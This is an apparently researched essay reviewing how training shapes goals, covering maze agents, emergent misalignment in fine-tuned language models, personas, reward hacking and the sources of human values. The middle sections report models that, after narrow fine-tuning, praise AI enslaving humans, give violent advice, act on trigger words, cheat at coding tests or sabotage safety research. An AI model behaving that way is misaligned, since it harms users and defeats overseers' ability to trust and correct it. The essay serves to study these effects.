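Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, **w**, and simulates how training would change them. Let **φ** be a list with a 1 for each feature an object has and a 0 for every other feature. The model gives the object a value

$$v = \boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot S\mathbf{w}$$

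*S*, the saliency matrix, controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the value of another. If the object is the only one in the maze, the model says that the agent reaches it with probability *p* = σ(*v*). Simulated training then increases

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, in which *h* is the entropy of the outcome, is largest when the simulated agent succeeds half the time, so it keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The slope of *J* with respect to *v* is (1 − τ*v*) *p*(1 − *p*), which is positive until *v* reaches 1/τ, so training raises the goal's value to that point and no further.

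With no other object in the maze, every step of the simulation changes **w** in the same direction, $S^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}$. This makes it possible to skip the simulation and calculate where it ends:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}} + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot S\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}\rVert^{2}}\; S^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}$$

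The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of the target. The settings of **w** that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training projects **w** onto that surface by moving it to the nearest point. This is the smallest change that gives the new goal its target value, and it changes nothing else.

A simplified case shows how this accounts for the experiments. Let *S* be the identity matrix, so that the agent learns every feature equally fast and never confuses two of them. Let the target value be 2 and let every feature start at 0. Training on a red cross adds 2, split equally between red and cross. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the object is already worth 1 because it is a cross, so training adds only 1 more, split equally between black and cross.

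| | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After training next on a black cross | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After training on a black cross alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Red keeps its value because the second stage doesn't update it. Cross gains value because both goals include it. Black reaches only 0.5, instead of the 1 it would have reached alone, because the agent's existing liking for crosses already supplied half the value needed.

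With these final values, a black cross is worth 2 and a red cross is worth 2.5. In a maze with both, the model predicts that the agent will go to the red cross 59% of the time, the black cross 36% of the time, and neither 5% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only black crosses. If the second goal had instead been a black ring, all four features would have ended at 1, whichever goal came first. This matches the finding that order mattered only when the goals shared a feature.

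Brown and Young fitted the matrix to their data and found that it is far from the identity matrix. Under the fitted matrix, with values starting at zero, training on a red cross gives crosses about twice as much value as red, while training on a red diamond gives red slightly more value than diamonds. The agents showed the same difference. The matrix also implies that training on crosses makes an agent value rings less.

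How well does the model predict behaviour? Brown and Young measured the distance between predicted and actual choices, so lower numbers are better:

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
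| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last training stage alone is clearly a poor predictor of what an agent will pursue. But a model given the goals an agent trained on, but not their order, fits nearly as well as the full model. Order affects accuracy more when the model has to predict two-stage agents from one-stage agents, though the difference is still modest. So the experiments give good evidence that early training matters, and weaker evidence that the full model captures how the order of training matters.

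The study also used only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent from a single random starting point. Brown and Young point out that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for using a single starting point. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. That suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals such as honesty, which nobody knows how to divide into parts.

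### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers also train language models in several stages, and they intend some later stages to shape a model's character as well as its skills. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that a narrow final stage can have surprisingly wide effects.

Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every response in the data was code with a security flaw that the user wasn't warned about. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave violent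 advice to people who asked harmless questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect almost disappeared in weaker models.

Such a result could reflect a goal, a persona or a habit, and these lead to different predictions. A model with a harmful goal should work towards the same outcome in different situations and try another method when one fails. A model with a harmful persona should misbehave in many unrelated ways, because harmful traits go together in the text it learned from, but it need not be working towards anything. A habit should appear mainly when a prompt resembles the training data. A model could have more than one of these.

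Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and their examples support this description. Praising Nazi ideology to one user and giving dangerous advice to another doesn't bring about any particular outcome. However, most of their questions called for only one reply, so a model with a long-term goal would have had little opportunity to show it.

A narrow habit of writing bad code cannot explain the results either. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The difference seems to have come from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, which looks malicious if it slipped flaws into a stranger's program but helpful if it gave a teacher the examples they asked for.

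The training also did more than wear away the model's earlier safety training. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. By contrast, models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming hostile in general. The effect also appeared in a base model, which had learned only to continue text and had never been trained to be a safe assistant.

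But misalignment also depended on the format of the question, which suggests a habit. It was more common when the question asked for an answer in the form of computer code. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The resulting model was also misaligned, most strongly when questions had the same format as the training data. They also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. A persona could still be responsible in these cases, with the format serving as a cue for it.

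Stopping the training early would probably not solve the problem. Betley and colleagues tested a smaller open model every ten training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to write different code from those trained on secure code before about step 40. Their alignment began to differ after that step, and both differences then continued to grow.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an answer counts as emergent misalignment. The base model could answer only in code, and one possible answer was a web script that makes the message "join my cult" pop up. The script is both a security flaw, which the model was trained to write, and an alarming thing to say. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) restricts the term to a real shift, caused by fine-tuning, on prompts and content outside the training domain. It offers 3,202 test items that measure eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, rather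 than asking a judge whether an answer is broadly misaligned. Separate scores should also help with the question of personas, because a shift in character should change several of the eight together.

### Evidence for and against a persona

The most direct evidence for personas comes from the networks' internal activity. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant.

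A correlation like this might be a side effect, so Vetter and colleagues also changed the features directly. Turning up a single feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model returned it almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates the important features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the fine-tuning data resembled the insecure code, it contained no such stories. On this account, the model had learned to portray villains much earlier, and fine-tuning made it more likely to do so.

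Brown and Young saw something similar in their mazes, where an agent's response to new training depended on what it already valued. One feature can produce misbehaviour, but this does not show that the model has a unified character.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of narrow harmful data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as a villain might. Others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned. The second pattern could mean that the models have no consistent persona, or that the persona is a liar or a hypocrite. Self-descriptions alone can't show which explanation is correct.

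*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that character is the right unit of analysis. In its experiments, fine-tuning a model on data written in a particular character changed its behaviour consistently across many contexts and left its general abilities intact. This is evidence against the idea that misaligned models are merely damaged. The result is less informative about models fine-tuned on insecure code, because that data did not depict a character.

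Harmful fine-tuning may impair a language model's ability to imitate many different people and keep them distinct, instead of just moving the assistant towards a harmful character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish these two effects. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires as the original model did when it played various personas. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, the change would be a shift towards a harmful character rather than a general breakdown.

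### When cheating spreads

Insecure code is an artificial case, since no developer would want to train on it. Reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated, can happen in ordinary training. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers have found emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues among their evidence that narrow misbehaviour can spread to deception or sabotage of safety research. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that reward hacking generalises widely.

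The survey treats goal misgeneralisation as closely related to reward hacking, but Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two with good reason. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, but the agent pursued something else and scored badly in the test. When a model cheats on a coding task, it scores well because the reward itself is faulty. Training on more levels with the coin in new places therefore pushes the CoinRun agent to change, while training on more coding tasks with the same fault only reinforces the cheating.

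How far a model's cheating spreads, and where, is evidence of what the model has learned. If it writes expected answers into its code but behaves normally elsewhere, a habit is enough to explain the cheating. A model that has learned to seek reward, like the fitness-seekers discussed earlier, should also cheat on essays and arithmetic whenever it thinks somebody is grading them, but it would have no obvious reason to misbehave where no reward is at stake. A model that sees itself as the kind of assistant that cheats might misbehave anywhere. Sabotage that earned no reward would therefore suggest that the model had learned this kind of persona, unless the sabotage served a long-term goal.

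### Training for good behaviour

If bad behaviour in one area can spread to others, good behaviour might too. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and education. Each conversation called for one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and could not be handled well just by being agreeable or refusing to help. For example, the model being trained might have to correct a medical claim or plan a risky software update in stages. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward.

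They then trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. The first used OpenAI's standard mix of training data, and the second used the same mix with 5% replaced by the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

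The more revealing experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of those improvements were significant. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 and the standard model scored 0.136, where 1 is perfect. It was also less deceptive in its written reasoning. Its gain on a general measure of misalignment was small and might have been due to chance. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instead left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved on tests of health advice.

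A habit tied to medical conversations would not reduce cheating on coding tasks, so the model must have learned something more general. Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret what it learned as a set of broad traits, close to a persona. But OpenAI's own figures suggest that any such persona only partly determines behaviour. Across a range of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11. A single underlying factor accounted for only 28% of the variation, though that is more than chance would produce.

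The model could also have improved by getting better at working out what graders reward, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues raised about varied training in general. The new conversations rewarded answers that met a grader's criteria for honesty and caution, and many alignment evaluations use graders with similar criteria. The coding result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a model whose only goal was a high grade would have good reason to cheat on an impossible task, though less if it recognised the task as a test of cheating. None of the evaluations required the model to pursue an outcome over a long period while accepting a lower score, so the results do not show that it has beneficial goals.

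Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, much as other researchers do to produce emergent misalignment. The model trained on all the beneficial traits kept higher alignment scores than the standard model, and its scores fell less. It was also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with prompts, though prompts could still steer it towards beneficial behaviour. In the mazes, an agent's first goal also affected what it learned from its second. A simple formula explains the maze result by showing that later training leaves features unchanged if they don't need to change. Nobody has yet shown that this explanation holds for language models, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say that isolating the sources of the effect will take further work.

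## How human values are produced

Several processes shape a person's fondness for apple cake. Over many generations, natural selection made some genes more common because they helped their carriers survive and reproduce. Those genes shape a brain whose reward circuitry responds to sweetness. During the person's lifetime, learning turns that response into a desire for particular things, such as the cake at a certain bakery. Later the person may give up sugar because their friends have or they have thought about their health.

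Singh and colleagues simulated selection, reward and learning in grid worlds, where the best reward function did not simply measure fitness. People are harder to study because researchers cannot inspect their reward functions directly, and because culture and reflection keep changing what they want.

"Values" can also mean either everything a person wants or only what they would name if asked for their deepest values. One contributor to the discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* thinks most people mean the second. The distinction matters because a theory might explain a fondness for cake well but a commitment to honesty badly.

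### From reward to wants

The best-understood step is the one from reward to wants. Let *V*(*s*) be the total future reward that a learner expects from situation *s*. The reward-prediction error δ is the difference between how well things turn out and how well the learner expected them to:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \qquad\qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the current reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the learner changes its expectations.

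Suppose a trainer makes a clicking sound just before giving a dog a treat. The treat is worth 1, α is 0.2, γ is 0.9, and the dog expects nothing after the treat. The click starts with a value of 0, so the first error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the click's value rises to 0.2. The second time, the error is 0.8 and the value rises to 0.36. After ten treats the value is about 0.89, so the next treat produces an error of only about 0.11.

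But if the dog isn't expecting a click, the click now produces an error of 0.9 × 0.89, or about 0.8. The sound has become rewarding in its own right and can reinforce whatever the dog was doing just before, such as sitting. If the trainer then clicks but gives no treat, the error is −0.89 and the value of the click falls to 0.71.

The firing of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, roughly tracks δ. These neurons fire more after an unexpected reward. Once the animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead, and they fire less than usual if the expected reward doesn't arrive. This is good evidence that brains use some version of the rule. It doesn't follow that the learner wants reward itself, a point Turner makes about AI training.

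The rule is also incomplete. On AXRP in 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats disliked it and learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the sprayer. All their experiences with it had been bad, so a single stored value would have kept them away.

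Pope argues, crediting the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, that the genome sets up predictors for particular sensations, such as salt in the mouth. During the rat's life, one of these predictors learns to predict salt from the sprayer. When the body runs short of salt, an innate circuit attracts the rat to anything that predicts salt. The genome can thus direct a rat towards a laboratory device that none of its ancestors encountered.

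### Two ways to apply the vocabulary to people

*Risks from Learned Optimization* treats natural selection as a base optimizer and people as mesa-optimizers. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular explanation of that paper, illustrates this with hunger. Natural selection produced hunger, and a hungry person works out that they can satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating some cheese. In this analogy, fitness is the base objective, and goals such as food and sex are mesa-objectives that used to correlate with fitness.

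In the other mapping, the base optimizer is learning within a lifetime, and the base objective is the reward that the brain's innate circuitry produces. The learned objective is whatever a person comes to want. Evolution supplies the meta-objective, because selection shapes the reward circuitry according to how well people who learn from it survive and reproduce.

| | Evolution as base optimizer | Lifetime learning as base optimizer |
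|---|---|---|
| Contraception | People will use it even if they know it prevents reproduction, because they want sex. Their goals have come apart from the base objective. | People will use it if sex without pregnancy still brings reward. Their learning has worked, but reward has come apart from fitness. |
| Sweeteners | People will like them, because sweetness was a good sign of energy in ancestral foods. | People will like them at first. If the brain also rewards the energy that arrives after a meal, experience should weaken the liking. |
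| Drug use | People will take drugs that satisfy their drives, even at a cost to fitness. | People who have tried a rewarding drug will crave it more than those who have only heard of it. People who haven't may avoid it to protect what they already care about. |

Both mappings predict that people will use contraception, so its popularity is not evidence for one over the other. Drug use is more informative. Many people believe that heroin would feel wonderful but have no wish to try it, while people who are addicted to it often want it badly. The second mapping easily explains this difference, because learning can only reinforce what a person has done or experienced. It also explains why two people with very similar genes can want quite different things.

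The fact that people avoid heroin is also evidence that what they value differs from what their brains reward. One answer in the discussion of values and the brain's reward system concludes that the brain is "not inner aligned, not even close". Its example is wireheading, or directly stimulating one's own reward circuitry. Most people find this unappealing, even though it would produce far more reward than anything they now value.

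One reply is that it is unclear what the brain is supposed to be aligned with. Pleasure is one candidate, but brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, and curiosity may be rewarding too. Someone who spent their life wireheading would learn very little. Until somebody specifies the brain's base objective, nobody can say how far a person's values depart from it.

The two mappings can both be correct, because they give different names to the same criterion, fitness. Similarly, a researcher can call the same score a base objective or a meta-objective in a recurrent network that learns. But the mappings lead to different conclusions about AI. Under the first mapping, contraception shows a learner failing to acquire its training objective, while under the second it shows that the outer process produced an imperfect reward, which is closer to a failure of outer alignment.

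### An innate system that steers a learned one

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns and stores almost everything a person knows. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for things like hunger and pain. These circuits send the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. In the rats, the learning subsystem learned where the salt was, and the steering subsystem determined whether salt was attractive.

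Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory (2022) starts from a similar view and describes what the learning produces. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that activates in situations like those where it earlier led to reward. For example, when a toddler happens to drink from a juice pouch and finds it rewarding, the brain reinforces whatever led to drinking. At first, this may only make the toddler grab pouches within reach. Once the toddler has a better model of the house, the same shard can favour a plan to walk to the kitchen.

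On this account, a person's values are a collection of such shards. Each one inclines the person toward some plans over others, and behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong they are. The theory predicts that what people want will vary with context, and that they will often refuse wireheading for the same reason that Turner's trash-collecting robot would leave its reward button alone.

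Neuroscience supports part of this. In the lamprey, a primitive fish, different brain regions promote different actions, such as mating or fleeing, and a structure called the striatum selects the action promoted most strongly. Mammals also have a striatum, but choosing between fleeing and mating is very different from weighing honesty against loyalty. Nobody has identified a shard in a human brain.

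ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on learning and found that its emphasis on context fits conditioning well. The theory leaves out top-down influence. For example, someone who reads about factory farms may stop wanting meat at home, in restaurants and at parties, without ever having had a bad meal. A theory in which values form separately in each context has to explain how one idea can change so many of them at once.

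### What the genome can specify

Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome can't directly build in a fear of death or a concern for family. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write a program that finds the AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where in the network it will form or how the network will encode it. Similarly, the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death, because every brain has to learn the concept of death.

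The genome can use signals that arrive in predictable places. For example, it could connect a simple detector for cute faces to the retina and have the detector trigger reward. Turner concludes that innate circuitry is fairly simple, and that even common human values and biases must come from that circuitry together with learning.

A circuit might be able to find learned concepts by location if they usually form in the same parts of the brain. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person where sighted people have it would fail in people born blind, yet they care about others too. Turner put the chance that the genome can detect several interesting kinds of thought at about 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

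Some replies to Turner suggest ways around the obstacle. One is that an innate circuit might respond to a crude stand-in for a concept during a critical period, until the learned concept takes over. For example, a newly hatched duckling imprints on the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. It will imprint on a person if it sees one first, as one would expect if the innate circuit used only rough cues.

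Another reply is that organisms regulated their temperature, energy and reproduction long before they had brains that could model the world. The genome could therefore specify a goal in terms of the body's internal state, such as not being hungry, and the organism could learn which things in the world bring that state about.

These replies weaken the conclusion more than the argument. The genome still doesn't encode the location of the concept, but it can set up a connection that learning will complete, as it seems to do for salt. Whether such connections could also produce love for a child or a sense of fairness is an open question. The answer matters a lot because Byrnes gives innate social drives a large role in human morality.

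Twins who grow up in different homes often have similar preferences, which might seem to show that the genome specifies more than Turner allows. *The heritability of human values* draws on behaviour genetics to criticize shard theory. But Pope accepts that genes matter a great deal. On AXRP, he said his first guess for any behavioural trait would be that genes and environment each account for about half of the differences between people.

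He thinks genes have most of this influence indirectly. Someone whose reward circuitry responds strongly to sugar is more likely to end up loving ice cream, although no gene encodes ice cream. People who find awe more rewarding than others do may be more drawn to religion. The religion example is speculative, but the general point is sound. Mathematical ability is also heritable, even though natural selection had no opportunity to build in algebra.

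A commenter on the behaviour-genetic critique adds that a brain can learn from scratch without being a blank slate. An untrained image-recognition network has random weights, but its designers built it to treat neighbouring pixels as related. The commenter also believes that innate rewards change with age, for instance when the sex drive increases at puberty. If so, a person's values could change for genetic reasons long after birth.

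### Values learned from language

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, puts much more weight on language. He notes that the brain's strongest rewards concern basic needs. Those rewards give a starving person clear direction, but most people in rich countries nearly always have enough to eat, so their innate rewards leave them a lot of freedom in what to pursue.

Millidge thinks that people fill this gap with concepts, such as justice or success, which they learn mainly from language. A child hears "fair" in thousands of sentences and learns what it goes with, much as a language model would. The concept acquires good or bad associations, some from the child's own rewards and some from what other people say. It then affects behaviour both because the child copies what others approve of and because the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, uses the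 concept to guide deliberate choices.

On this account, values are only loosely connected to innate drives and can change in response to an argument or a book. Millidge calls his proposal speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Byrnes, Pope, Turner and Millidge agree that brains learn both by prediction and from reward, and that the genome doesn't contain a list of human values. They disagree about where the content of a value comes from. Byrnes attributes much of it to innate drives. Shard theory emphasizes the particular events a person found rewarding, and Millidge emphasizes the language and culture the person grew up with.

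Part of this disagreement arises because "values" can mean either desires or ideals. Shard theory easily explains a toddler's wish for juice, while Millidge's account works best for the ideals an adult would name. Neuroscience provides good evidence for what the two accounts share, such as dopamine's role in learning and the hypothalamus's role in hunger. It cannot yet show how a brain stores a commitment to honesty, or how much of that commitment would survive without other people's approval.

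### Culture and reflection

Mallen, who proposed the behavioural selection model of AI motivations, thinks selection in the ancestral environment leaves a huge amount of human motivation unexplained. He attributes this unexplained motivation to cultural evolution. People copy values from parents, friends and strangers, and some values spread more easily than others. A religious order that requires celibacy can last for centuries by recruiting and teaching new members, although they have no children to inherit their genes.

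Culture can also change much faster than genes. Pope estimated in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that one brain update carries at least as much information as one generation of selection.

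Culture is a generating process for human values, but it usually has no meta-objective. The values that spread are the ones people notice, remember and pass on, whether or not they benefit anyone. However, schools and parents sometimes shape children's values on purpose.

People also revise their own values. One contributor to the discussion of the brain's reward system describes someone choosing between a cosy weekend at home and a skiing trip. They may know which would be more comfortable and which would leave better memories, but they still have to decide what kind of life they want to lead. If they choose skiing, staying at home starts to look lazy and being cold starts to look like a chance to build resilience. The contributor thinks people adopt life goals in a similar way, by making them part of their identity, and may then pursue a goal even after it stops meeting the needs that first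 made it attractive.

Existing values affect which new ones a person accepts. Suppose someone who grew up believing it wrong to steal discovers utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever makes people happiest overall. Utilitarianism might permit robbing a bank to help the poor. They could reject it, use it only for questions such as where to donate, or adopt a version that includes a rule against stealing. In each case, they would still judge theft by their earlier value.

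The answer that gives this example proposes that, because the brain gradually removes circuits it doesn't use, circuits that lead people to keep using them tend to last. If so, values would tend to persist without any drive that evolved to protect them. This would also help explain why people resist wireheading and why values change less with age. But one commenter calls it a strong claim and points out that simpler explanations, such as curiosity, could account for some of the same behaviour. Nobody in the discussion offers a test to distinguish between these explanations.

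### How much the evolution analogy supports

People often use human evolution as evidence that AIs will acquire the wrong goals. They argue that natural selection "trained" people for genetic fitness, but people use contraception, so an AI trained to share human values may also end up with other values. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call evolution only an evocative analogy.

Pope argues that differences between ancestral and modern people do not show that a goal generalized badly. Showing that would require training a system in one environment and then watching the same system behave differently in another. Modern people learned from birth in the modern environment, not in the ancestral one. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two copies of a network trained on different data, which we should expect to behave differently.

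Pope also points out that the brain's training signals don't include genetic fitness. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose loss leaves out what the developer wants, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervene while it learned. In ordinary training, developers choose the data, decide which actions to reward, and can correct mistakes as they appear. He therefore considers learning within a human lifetime the closer parallel to training a network. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he adds that scientists can observe and experiment on lifetime learning today, whereas nobody can measure most of the selection pressures on our ancestors.

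The argument about separate training runs works best for people who grew up with modern contraception. A woman who was already 35 when the pill became available had learned what she wanted in a world without it. If she started taking it straight away, her case looks more like one trained system being used in a new environment. But her brain was still learning, so she wasn't much like a network with frozen weights.

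Contraception may also be a poor example because people mostly still care about the particular things that natural selection favoured, such as sex, status and their children. Many want children for their own sake and work hard to protect them. Selection favoured different traits in different conditions, rather than one fixed trait called fitness. For example, it favoured dark moths when soot blackened the trees and pale ones when the air became cleaner. People also limited the size of their families long before the pill, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have tended to have fewer than farmers.

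*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a success by evolution's measure, because intelligence enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. If intelligence usually led animals to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of clever species that died out. However, these outcomes don't show what goals people have, because a population can grow for a long time while its members pursue proxies. We also can't infer from past growth what will happen once technology gives people easier ways to satisfy those proxies.

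*The Standard Analogy* presents the dispute as a dialogue. One character expects the goals of the first artificial general intelligence to bear no resemblance to its training objective. The other, Simplicia, replies that engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The CoinRun agents show that this doesn't always work, but they also make evolution less necessary to the argument. Human evolution happened only once, whereas experiments on networks can show how often training produces the wrong goal and what changes the result.

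Some defenders of the analogy instead compare a human lifetime to what a trained model does while it works through a prompt, and evolution to the training that set its weights. The weights stay fixed while the model works, as a person's genes do during a lifetime. Developers who let a model reason at great length about a hard problem and reward only the final answer come closer to Pope's conditions than he expected any sensible developer to. But even 100,000 steps of reasoning per update would be far short of a billion, and developers can inspect the reasoning or stop it partway through. The comparison becomes closer if models keep memories from one task to the next and learn from one another, because what they learn can then accumulate without changing their weights, as human culture accumulates without changing genes.

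## What people and models can report about the sources of their goals

Someone who buys apple cake on the way home might say that they want cake, that they care more about taste than price, and that they love cake because their grandmother used to bake it. The first statement reports a current want, the second reports how much different considerations weigh in a choice, and the third reports where a want came from. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The buyer may know that they want cake without realising that the smell from the doorway drew them in, and may know both without knowing whether their grandmother's baking contributed to their love of cake.

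Introspective access is the ability to report correctly on one's own mental states or processes by looking inward. A correct report isn't enough to establish it. The buyer could work out that taste matters more to them than price because they always buy the most expensive slice, but so could a friend who had watched them shop. Researchers therefore have to check both whether a report is true and whether an outsider could have guessed it.

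### The case against access

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On their account, people explain their behaviour using a theory about what would plausibly cause it, so the explanation is right when the theory happens to be right.

In their best-known study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said no.

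In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were later more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the frequency of the target words from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide" instead.

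When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But this is weak evidence that they could tell what had influenced their answers. Suppose 40 students learn a pair and 8 of them give the target word, but about 4 of those 8 would have given it anyway. Even if exactly 4 students report an influence, they may not be the ones who were influenced. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for another the reports outnumbered the estimated cases of influence by more than two to one.

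People also reported influences that experiments didn't detect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect. Others read an extract from a novel, and 86% of those who saw a passage about a baby's dirty crib said it had increased the extract's emotional impact, but cutting the passage made no detectable difference. Students who read the shortened version predicted that the passage would have almost the same effect as the others reported, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared theory of what moves readers.

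Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The experiments also tested what people could say seconds or minutes later, without coaching or a warning to pay attention, so they don't show that people could never be accurate.

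Other critics complained that the 1977 article never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related study by Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence of introspective access where the original had found none. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what the shoppers could have been reporting through introspection. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softest may be reporting that impression correctly, even if the pair felt softest only because it came last. The shopper would then be right about the consideration that decided the choice, while misreporting or not mentioning what produced that consideration.

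### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their own method, choice blindness, produces explanations that researchers can check one at a time.

In the original experiment, participants saw pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive of the two faces. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs, so participants received the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70% were still undetected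 after the experiment.

Some participants explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have attracted them to the other face. But some mentioned features missing from the photograph in their hand, which could mean that they still partly remembered why they had chosen the original.

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier comparisons of the reasons people gave in swapped and ordinary trials found no significant difference on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotionality. So a listener can't identify an invented explanation by how it sounds. The ordinary explanations may still have been true, because a true reason and a false one can sound equally confident.

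*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) extended the method to moral opinions. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some people rated general principles, while others rated topical issues such as government surveillance of e-mail. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come away and exposed reversed versions of two statements. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from reading e-mails now found their rating beside a statement that it should be permitted to.

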